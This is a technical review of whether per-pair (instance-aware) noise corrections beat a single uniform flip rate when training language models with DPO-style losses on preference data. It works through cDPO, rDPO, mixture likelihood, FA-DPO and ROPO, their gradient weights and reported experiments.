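# Do instance-aware preference losses beat uniform noise corrections on real preference data?

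## Preference data, label errors and the question at issue

Preference data are records of comparisons in which a person or a model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers use large collections of these marks to train a language model towards the kind of answer people prefer, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Some of the marks are wrong, and researchers have proposed two families of training losses to account for these errors. A uniform correction assumes the same error rate for every comparison, while an instance-aware loss estimates how far to trust each mark. Instance-aware losses often look much better than uniform corrections when the experimenters have added the errors themselves. The question is whether they also look better on real data, with whatever errors are already there.

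Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is a fluent account of the Electoral College, supposedly from a government website, that gives the wrong number of electors (270 instead of 538) and the wrong number needed to win (250 instead of 270). The people who wrote the pair marked the apology as better because it is honest. Models that Bai and colleagues had trained to predict crowdworkers' choices strongly favoured the fluent answer.

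### From a pair to a loss

The usual way of turning pairs into a training signal starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical quality, its reward, and that the probability of someone preferring y_w to y_l is

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two responses and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters.

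The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, cut out the middle step. They considered a language model that maximises reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and showed that the reward of a response is then readable from the language model itself. It equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the response under the trained model over its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference, which leaves the margin:

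m = β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y after prompt x. The same quantity under the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts, is π_ref(y | x). The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A positive margin means that training has moved the model towards the chosen response more than towards the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts m in the place of r_w − r_l and minimises the average over all pairs of

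L_DPO = −log σ(m)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2.

The gradient shows why a reversed label does damage. It weights each pair by σ(−m), the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite order. If the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. Reversing the label changes the margin to −2 and the weight to 0.88, so the pair pushes the parameters about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. Removing the weight is no solution, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. It is less clear how much harm reversed labels do in practice. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found that DPO held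 up under noise in some settings, but that its performance dropped significantly once the noise rate was high.

### What counts as a wrong label

"Noise" covers at least three things in this literature. The first is a slip, where an annotator loses attention or misreads a sentence and gives a label they would take back on a second look. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this in its discussion of distracted annotators, though it also includes malicious tampering. The second is a near tie, where neither response is clearly better and the label is close to a coin toss. The third is a real difference of taste, where careful people disagree and would keep disagreeing. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 taxonomy built from two datasets, includes many of these. Annotators split over how a response should be organised, over requests that depend on personal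 taste, and over refusals, including which of two refusals is better.

Slips, near ties and differences in taste need different remedies. Reversing the label corrects a slip, but it does not help with a near tie, where the opposite label is no better supported and the model should learn a small margin. Where tastes differ, there may be no single preference to learn, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating preferences as uniform skews a model towards the majority. Their survey treats the three problems separately, as noise, distinguishability and heterogeneity, but other papers merge some of them. Chowdhury and colleagues count both incorrect and ambiguous pairs as noisy and model them all as random flips. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort labels into clean, flipped and tied, which separates slips from near ties but does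 not account for differences in taste.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts some disagreement even when annotators make no mistakes. If one response leads by 0.4 in reward, the probability that an annotator prefers it is σ(0.4), or about 0.60, so about 40 in 100 annotators will pick the other. Differences in taste are also partly systematic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model could learn.

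Calling a label wrong also presupposes a target preference, which specifies whose preference the label should record and about what. In the election pair, a crowdworker who did not check the figures would choose the fluent answer in good faith. The label would be right as a record of that worker's preference but wrong as a record of what an informed reader would prefer. Such a case is plausible, since Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking and noticed that these workers often preferred responses containing dead web links.

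Re-annotation, in which people or models relabel existing pairs, can unintentionally change what the labels measure. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to clean the HH-RLHF dataset, with instructions to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally and to make no choice if both responses were toxic or harmful. The original workers had judged helpfulness and harm in separate tasks. Where GPT-4 disagrees with a worker, the worker may have erred, or the two may have applied different criteria.

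### Uniform and pair-specific flips

Most robust losses set these difficulties aside. They suppose that every pair has a label reflecting the target preference, and that something then reverses it with a probability ε, the flip rate. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the order that the dataset shows, the chance of seeing that order after possible flips is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

For example, this is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. When p is 0.5, it is 0.5 for any ε, so flipping labels on a perfect tie has no detectable effect on the data.

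A uniform flip rate is a single value, ε, for the whole dataset. Both the earlier cDPO loss and Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO use one. Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. A pair-specific flip rate varies with the content of each pair. Xu and colleagues estimate theirs from the two responses' lengths, the probabilities the model assigns them and their implicit rewards, reasoning that labeling mistakes are more likely when answers are long or hard to read.

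An average flip rate of 10% could mean that every label has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, or that a fifth of the labels are coin tosses and the rest are correct. In the first case, it makes sense to distrust every label slightly and equally. In the second, it would be best to ignore the random fifth and trust the rest completely, if someone could identify which labels were random.

### Injected flips and labels as released

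Researchers commonly test a robust loss by adding label errors to the training data. A simple way is to add them at random. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair with probability p, so the labels carry no information at p = 0.5 and are all reversed at p = 1.

Xu and colleagues instead use a rule to choose which labels to flip. A logistic model with randomly initialised parameters computes a flip probability from each pair's features. They adjust the model until the desired share of pairs has a probability above 0.8, then reverse the labels of those pairs. The resulting errors cluster in pairs with particular features, so a method that uses those features could learn the pattern.

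The advantage of injecting flips is that the experimenter knows exactly which labels were flipped. But the released labels already contain an unknown number of natural errors in unknown places, and the injected flips are added on top of them. If 10% of the labels were wrong to begin with and an experimenter flips a random 20%, the result is 26% wrong labels, not 30%, because some of the flips correct existing errors. Experimenters sometimes filter the data first. Before injecting flips into the UltraFeedback dataset, Xu and colleagues removed pairs whose two responses had scores within half a point of each other. By that measure, nearly a third of the training pairs were near ties, and removing them left 42,400 of 61,100. For the runs without injected flips, they kept the full training set.

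### Three datasets

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers conversed with a language model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses or, in a separate task designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what these words meant, excluded comparisons with the weakest stated preference, and included no ties. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time. Papers that use HH-RLHF do not always train on the same pairs. For instance, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) discards samples longer than 512 tokens and keeps 70,781 for training.

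Unlike HH-RLHF, which records human choices, UltraFeedback contains ratings by a model. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn these scores into pairs, researchers usually take the top-scored answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. An error in this dataset is therefore a mistake in GPT-4's scoring, or a difference between GPT-4's standards and those of the people whose preferences the scores are meant to represent.

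*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes HH-Golden, which has 42,500 pairs, as a processed version of HH-RLHF. It replaces the chosen responses with better ones. It is a different dataset rather than a re-annotation of HH-RLHF, since nobody checked which of the original labels were wrong. The replacement also makes the two responses in each pair far easier to tell apart. With no injected flips, a small model that Xu and colleagues trained with plain DPO ordered 98.9% of HH-Golden test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% on UltraFeedback. A result on HH-Golden is therefore weak evidence about how a loss handles the natural errors in HH-RLHF.

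### Two scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the trained model orders the same way as the label, which is when its margin is positive. It is easy to compute and needs no judge. But held-out labels also contain errors, and the "clean" test set in an injection experiment is often just one with no added flips. If a random 10% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a true lead of 5 points between two models shrinks to 4. Errors that cluster in certain kinds of pair could even reverse a lead, because a model scores higher by reproducing them.

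Win rate measures how often a model's answers beat an opponent's answers to the same prompts. A judge, nowadays usually another language model, compares the answers, and the score is wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of comparisons. What a win rate means depends on the opponent. Rafailov and colleagues used the dataset's chosen responses in their dialogue experiments, Xu and colleagues used the SFT model, and Cho and colleagues used a model trained with DPO. In one of the comparisons by Cho and colleagues, on UltraFeedback prompts, the SFT model had a win rate of only 16% against DPO, so plain DPO, with no label correction, has a win rate of about 84% against the SFT model.

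A model that has begun to write poor answers can still rank other answers well, so its accuracy can stay high while its win rate drops sharply. When Xu and colleagues reversed 10% of HH-Golden's training labels, the accuracy of plain DPO fell from 98.9% to 93.5%, while its win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

### Three views

One view is that a single flip rate is enough. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a loss built on the right rate matches the clean DPO loss on average, without anyone having to guess which labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues argue instead that the correction must differ from pair to pair, because the chance of an annotation error depends on what the annotator is reading. A third view is that careful tuning of ordinary DPO and better data, which *Elephant in the Room* tried to get by cleaning HH-RLHF, matter more than either correction.

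## The case for one flip rate

At least three versions of the DPO loss assume that labels are flipped at a known, uniform rate ε. They treat doubtful labels very differently, and one already does part of what instance-aware losses are meant to do.

The model being trained gives the labelled order probability p = σ(m), where m is the margin. The DPO loss is L(w,l) = −log p for the pair as labelled and L(l,w) = −log(1 − p) with the label reversed.

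### Three losses from one assumption

The most direct method is maximum likelihood. The chance of seeing the labelled order after possible flips is the mixture likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the loss:

L_mix = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

At ε = 0 this is the DPO loss. Setting ε = 0.1 treats every label as having a 10% chance of being wrong, so the loss never exceeds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, however low a probability p the model gives the label. The DPO loss has no upper bound and reaches 6.9 at p = 0.001.

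Eric Mitchell, who also worked on DPO, proposed the second loss in a 2023 technical note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Conservative DPO (cDPO) replaces the hard label with a soft one:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w)

Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the mixture likelihood by Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

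log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] ≥ (1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)

Changing the signs turns this into an upper bound, so the cDPO loss is never below the mixture loss. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and the gap grows as p approaches 0 or 1. The bound is loosest on labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With ε = 0.1, the mixture loss is 1.71 and the cDPO loss is 2.08 at p = 0.1, while at p = 0.001 they are 2.29 and 6.22.

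cDPO also has an odd relationship to random flips. These already pull the observed preferences towards 50%. At ε = 0.1, plain DPO with plenty of data learns 0.82 where the true probability is 0.9. cDPO softens the labels a second time and learns 0.756, which is further from the truth than no correction at all. It may still help against overfitting, the usual reason for label smoothing in classification.

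Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) has a minus sign where cDPO has a plus, and then rescales:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

They adapted it from work in 2013 on classification with noisy labels. Its selling point is that it is unbiased, and the proof is short. Let A be the DPO loss for the correct order and B the DPO loss for the reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is wrong, A and B change places, and the loss is [(1 − ε)B − εA] / (1 − 2ε). The average is

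[(1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε) = A

since the terms in B cancel and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. For example, if the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the loss is −0.17 when the label is right and 2.58 when it is wrong. Nine parts of the first and one of the second make 0.105, which is the DPO loss on the clean label.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the other two losses are biased in this sense. The bias matters for cDPO, which arrives at 0.756 instead of the true 0.9. It matters much less for the mixture likelihood, because two losses can have different values and still be minimized at the same point. With the right ε and enough data, the mixture likelihood also recovers 0.9.

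### Gradient weights

Each of these losses has the same gradient as DPO except for the weight it puts on the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues work out the weights for cDPO and rDPO. Xu and colleagues give the weight for the mixture likelihood, which their FA-DPO loss uses with an ε that varies from pair to pair. At ε = 0.1 the weights are:

| Loss | Weight | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
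| DPO | 1 − p | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| rDPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.225 | 0.625 | 1.025 |
| Mixture likelihood | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε] | 0.088 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the right-hand column, the model contradicts the label, so the label may well be a mistake, yet rDPO's weight pushes harder towards it than plain DPO's does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that rDPO also pushes harder towards the correct labels, which are in the majority.

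Suppose the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 on each of ten similar pairs, and one of the ten labels is reversed. Under DPO, nine pairs push toward the correct order with a weight of 0.1 each and the tenth pushes back with 0.9, so the net push is zero and the probability stays at 0.9. Under cDPO the net push is −0.8, which lowers the probability. Under rDPO it is 9 × 0.225 − 1.025 = 1.0, the same as DPO would get from ten clean labels. The mixture likelihood gives about 0.39, which is also toward the correct order.

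The mixture likelihood also discounts contradicted labels pair by pair, though in a different way, even though it assumes a single flip rate for the whole dataset. With a flip rate of 10%, its weight is highest, at 0.5, when p is 0.25, and falls as p decreases further, to 0.07 at p = 0.01. The weight is the DPO push for the given label times the probability that this label is right, minus the push for the opposite label times the probability that the given label is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 is as likely to be wrong as right, while one at 0.9 is almost 99% likely to be right.

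*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes a similar requirement, that the influence of a flipped label should vanish as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. In robust statistics, this property is called redescending. The paper proves that DPO, cDPO and rDPO all lack it. At ε = 0.1, the weights of these losses approach 1, 0.9 and 1.125 as p goes to zero. The weight of the mixture likelihood, which is not among the five losses in the paper's theorem, approaches zero.

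Discounting is risky because a model that is confidently wrong will also discount correct labels. It also complicates comparisons between the two families of losses, because FA-DPO differs from cDPO and rDPO both in letting ε vary and in using the mixture likelihood. If FA-DPO beat them, that would not show that the varying ε was responsible. The natural control is the mixture likelihood with a single ε.

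### When to stop training

The zero in the cDPO row marks a stopping point. The weight vanishes when p reaches 1 − ε, at a margin of

m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 0.4 for ε = 0.4. Beyond that margin the weight is negative and pulls the pair back. Every pair has the same target, whether the better answer wins by a mile or by a hair.

rDPO has no such point. Its weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1, and for large margins the loss is close to −m/8. It keeps falling for as long as the margin grows. The proof of unbiasedness does not prevent this, because it averages over all the ways the labels might have been flipped, while training uses a single set of labels. If each pair occurs once, a large enough model can raise every margin, including those of the mislabelled pairs, and lower the rDPO loss without limit.

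Plain DPO has a milder version of the problem. According to *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow towards infinity, and the probability of the chosen responses can go to zero. But the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, which slows this process. rDPO keeps pushing the margin up, so the number of training steps and the learning rate effectively become part of the method. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory avoids the issue by assuming that the parameters and rewards are bounded.

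Dividing by 1 − 2ε also enlarges the steps. At the start of training, when every p is 0.5, the rDPO weight is 0.5/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 0.4 that is 2.5, five times the DPO weight. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, cancel much of this difference, but simple gradient descent does not. A fair comparison therefore needs a separately tuned learning rate for each loss.

### Why the order survives

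The best argument for a single rate is that the variation between pairs may hardly matter. Let ε_i be the flip probability of pair i, p the true probability that people prefer the first answer, and q the probability that the label favours it. Then

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε_i)(p − ½)

As long as ε_i is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε_i is positive, and q is on the same side of ½ as p. A true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66 at a flip rate of 30%, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.59 at 5%. Flips shrink preferences by different amounts but never reverse them. (They do reverse them where ε_i exceeds ½, and no uniform correction can undo that.)

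*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a learned reward ranks all responses as the true reward does, the model trained on it has a higher expected true reward than the reference model, even if the sizes of the rewards are wrong. This is a low bar, since it guarantees only an improvement over the reference model, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

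Some errors that look systematic also reduce to a single flip rate. Suppose annotators wrongly pick the first answer 20% of the time when the second is better, and never make the opposite mistake. If the answers appear in random order, the flip rate is 10% whichever answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general equivalence of this kind. They also mention annotators who favour GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. That case is harder because shuffling the answers does not hide GPT-4's style, which a model can learn.

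Learned rewards can rank two responses differently from the majority label on that pair. DPO, like the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a single reward, and the rewards have to fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose people prefer answer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.9, all for the same prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, they then prefer A to C with probability 0.93. If 40% of the A–C labels are flipped, and no others, A beats C only 59% of the time. When every comparison is equally frequent, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by their total share of wins. A has 0.60 + 0.59 = 1.19, and B has 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30, so the fit puts B first even though no flip rate is above 40%. rDPO would give the same ranking at any ε, because it stretches all the observed shares away from ½ by the same factor.

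Real datasets often have only one pair per prompt, but the same conflict can arise between prompts because the model judges them using shared features. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) studies this in a linear model, where the preferences to be learned form a vector. If flips are random and the features are symmetrically distributed, flips shorten the fitted vector without changing its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change its direction, even when they affect a minority of pairs.

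Their simulations measure both effects. The table gives averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, with all methods tuned on clean validation data. The uniform mixture is a 1988 version by the statistician J. B. Copas, and RW-DPO is Luo and colleagues' instance-aware loss. Relative error is the distance from the true vector divided by that vector's length, and the angle is in radians.

| Method | Random flips: relative error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: relative error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
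|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| DPO on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |

rDPO has almost exactly the same angle as DPO in both settings, so its whole advantage is in the length. The order-preservation argument predicts this for random flips, and it makes the advantage look less impressive. In DPO a developer can also change the length by adjusting β. The feature-dependent flips do far more damage to the direction, and no method repairs much of it.

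More surprisingly, the uniform mixture comes close to RW-DPO even on the flips that depend on the features. Luo and colleagues report that RW-DPO's lead in relative error is consistent across repetitions, but it is only 0.004 in each setting. A single ε gives most of the improvement over DPO.

### The price of one parameter

A single rate can also be estimated from relatively few relabelled pairs. If careful annotators relabelled 1,000 random pairs and found 10% of the original labels wrong, the standard error would be about one percentage point. A separate probability for each pair would have to be estimated from that pair's one label. The difficulty with a single rate is getting reliable labels to check against. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes cDPO and rDPO as estimating the rate on clean validation data,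 which released datasets do not come with.

Even with the right ε, flips cost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of the parameters learned with rDPO is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The simple form holds for models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and the data have to cover those features well. For neural networks the bound includes a further term that does not vanish as n grows. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. Because the error falls with the square root of n, matching the guarantee for clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or about 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

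The variance of the rDPO loss behaves similarly. For a pair with margin m, Chowdhury and colleagues' formula simplifies to ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14m² at a flip rate of 10% and 6m² at 40%. Because the variance is proportional to m², the loss gets noisier as the margins grow, and they keep growing for the reason given above.

Assuming flips when there are none also increases error. On clean labels in Luo and colleagues' simulations, the relative error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO, 0.311 for the uniform mixture and 0.445 for rDPO. rDPO's error on clean labels was higher than its average error with flips.

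### The experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on data built to satisfy its assumptions. The task was to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A GPT-2 model wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then flipped each label with 40% probability.

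After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on the unflipped labels. cDPO scored 0.83. DPO trained on the flipped labels scored 0.88, but its score was erratic, falling from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400. In a parallel test with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the rDPO-style correction again scored highest, at 0.94. The smoothed loss scored 0.87 and the uncorrected loss 0.78, so smoothing helped in this test, although it did worse than no correction in the first.

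This is strong evidence that rDPO can work when flips are random, very frequent and occur at a known rate. But the task has little in common with human preference data, because it excludes near ties and uses a classifier as the judge.

Their second experiment used HH-RLHF, and it used the labels as released. The paper describes no flipping for this dataset and calls its true noise level unknown. The experimenters tried ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with rDPO and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then used 0.1 for cDPO as well. The results are percentage improvements over the starting model in the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses:

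| Loss | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 24.32 | 51.20 |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, although Llama-2-13b-chat judged the smaller model and GPT-4 the larger. This is early evidence that a uniform correction can help with natural errors. But rDPO's lead over DPO is modest, at about 2 and 5 points, and the published figures have no error bars. The experiments also tried four settings for rDPO but ran cDPO only with the one that worked best for rDPO.

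The choice of 0.1 does not mean that a tenth of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. It was the lowest value tried, and accuracy is a poor guide to the flip rate because it depends only on how the two responses are ranked, which a uniform correction barely changes.

### Later tests with known rates

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback. They flipped up to 40% of the labels at random and gave rDPO the true injected rate. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against reference responses. With 40% flips, the win rates on HH-RLHF were 79.6% for DPO and 79.7% for both cDPO and rDPO. On UltraFeedback they were 55.5% for DPO, 54.4% for cDPO and 55.2% for rDPO. DPO lost only about 5 points on each dataset compared with no injected flips, as one would expect if order matters most, and the corrections recovered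 essentially none of that loss.

Luo and colleagues found a larger effect with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared each method with DPO trained without injected flips, so a 50% win rate means no loss of quality. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the win rate was 40.7% for DPO, 45.3% for rDPO and 36.8% for cDPO. rDPO therefore recovered about half of the win rate DPO lost to the flips, while cDPO did worse than DPO. The two instance-aware losses in the same test both averaged about 54%.

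The two studies differ in model, β, training length and opponent, so it is hard to explain why rDPO helped in only one of them. The poor results of cDPO are easier to explain, because it shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk.

Neither study tested the uniform mixture likelihood on a language model. The closest method tested is the sigmoid loss in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, which applies the same formula, 1 − p, to every pair. The losses for a label and its reverse add up to 1, so uniform flips rescale the average loss and add a constant. This leaves the minimum unchanged, and the method doesn't need to know ε. The loss's gradient weight is p(1 − p), which, like the mixture weight, approaches zero when the model gives a label very low probability. With 40% flips, the sigmoid loss reached 82.1% on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, ahead of DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points.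 With no injected flips, it was ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points.

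## The case for correcting each pair separately

The main objection to a single flip rate, raised by Xu and colleagues, is that errors depend on what the annotator is reading. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly object to "one-size-fits-all" losses, which treat clear and doubtful pairs alike.

Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are easy to judge and have a flip rate of 2%, while the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 18%. Before any flips, people prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both halves. After the flips, the better answer is labelled as preferred 88% of the time in the easy half and 76% in the hard half. The uniform mixture likelihood corrects both halves for the average flip rate of 10%. With plenty of data, it learns a preference of 0.98 for the easy pairs, which is too strong, and 0.82 for the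 hard ones, which is too weak. Correcting with separate rates of 2% and 18% would give 0.9 for both.

Both results still rank the better answer first. But a single model trained on both halves will give too much weight to whatever distinguishes good answers in the easy pairs.

Using a single noise rate also misestimates how likely individual labels are to be right. If the model gives a labelled order a probability of 0.1, then by Bayes' rule the label is 84% likely to be right on an easy pair and 34% likely on a hard one. With a 10% rate for every pair, both probabilities become 50%.

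### FA-DPO: a flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), estimates each pair's flip probability by logistic regression:

ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

Here h is a list of features of the pair, ω holds a coefficient for each feature, and ω₀ is a constant. The six features are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model in training, and of their implicit rewards. Lengths and log-probabilities are proxies for how hard the responses are to read, and the rewards are proxies for how confidently the model can tell them apart. As written, the log-probability covers the whole response, so it tends to fall with length and is partly a second measure of it.

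The flip model in FA-DPO has only seven parameters, shared across the whole dataset. One label per pair would be too little data to estimate a separate parameter for each pair reliably. The shared model works only if the labeling errors follow a pattern that its features can express.

FA-DPO cannot represent some plausible patterns of label noise. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, since the order in the dataset may itself be wrong. If annotators favour long answers whatever their quality, only the labels in favour of the longer answer are suspect. FA-DPO has to give them the same ε as labels in favour of the shorter answer, because its features record how much the lengths differ but not which answer won.

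The flip model and the language model both minimise the mixture likelihood loss, with each pair's own ε in place of the single one. Xu and colleagues start training with a warm-up on plain DPO, relying on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. The two models then take turns, starting with the flip model, and each trains while the other stays fixed. Xu and colleagues tried turns of 20 and 50 batches.

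The loss itself gives another reason for the warm-up. Its derivative with respect to ε is

(2p − 1) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

At the start of training, p is 0.5 for every pair, so the derivative is zero and the flip model does not update. Once margins have formed, a pair with p below 0.5 raises ε and a pair with p above 0.5 lowers it. Since all pairs share the seven parameters, ε becomes high for the kinds of pair that the model often ranks opposite to their labels.

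For the language model, the gradient weight of the mixture likelihood has a simpler form than the one in the earlier table. It equals w − p, where

w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

is the probability that the label is right, given what the model currently predicts. When ε is below ½, w is larger than p and the pair pushes towards its label. At exactly ½ the two are equal and the pair drops out. Above ½ the weight turns negative, and the model learns the opposite of the label. With ε = 0.8 and p = 0.5, for example, the weight is −0.3. Xu and colleagues present this reversal as a form of self-correction that cDPO and rDPO lack. It is the clearest thing a pair-specific rate can do that a uniform one can't, because a single rate above ½ would mean that most of the dataset was wrong.

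Xu and colleagues give the flip model all six features when they use the labels as released. In their runs with injected flips, they give it only the lengths, so that it cannot match the flipping rule exactly.

### ROPO: weaker gradients and a filter

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, do not estimate a flip probability for any pair. They combine a loss that plays down contradicted labels with a filter that removes the worst of them. The loss adds the sigmoid loss, 1 − p, to the DPO loss:

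L_ROPO = c[−log p + α(1 − p)], with c = 4α / (1 + α)²

The gradient weight is c(1 − p)(1 + αp), where the constant c only scales the weight so that its maximum is 1. Liang and colleagues set α to 14 in their main experiments, which lets the sigmoid term dominate. The weight is then about 1 at p = 0.5, 0.54 at p = 0.1 and 0.28 at p = 0.01. As p approaches 0, the DPO term keeps the weight from falling below about 0.25. Liang and colleagues keep that term because the sigmoid loss alone drives every preference towards certainty, which they worry could discriminate against minorities.

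The filter comes from an optimisation problem in which each pair has a weight between 0 and 1, the weights have a fixed sum, and the goal is to minimise the weighted loss. The solution sets the weights of the highest-loss pairs to 0 and all the others to 1. ROPO therefore alternates between training the model and dropping a fixed share of pairs. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20%.

Because ROPO's loss falls steadily as p rises, the pairs with the highest losses are those with the lowest margins. The DPO loss would sort the same model's pairs in the same order, so ROPO's loss can help the filter only by changing the margins that the model learns.

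Liang and colleagues have a theorem on how close a model's probabilities must be to their optimum for a loss to separate right labels from wrong ones reliably. With a flip rate of 30% and pairs on which 60% of people prefer the better answer, the probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum for DPO losses, while 50 points is enough for the sigmoid loss. The tolerances differ because the optimum is 0.54 for DPO and 1 for the sigmoid loss, and each tolerance is just the distance from 0.5, where training starts, to the optimum. The theorem shows that the sigmoid loss's optimum is further away, which may spread the margins out, but not that the loss needs less training to tell good labels from bad.

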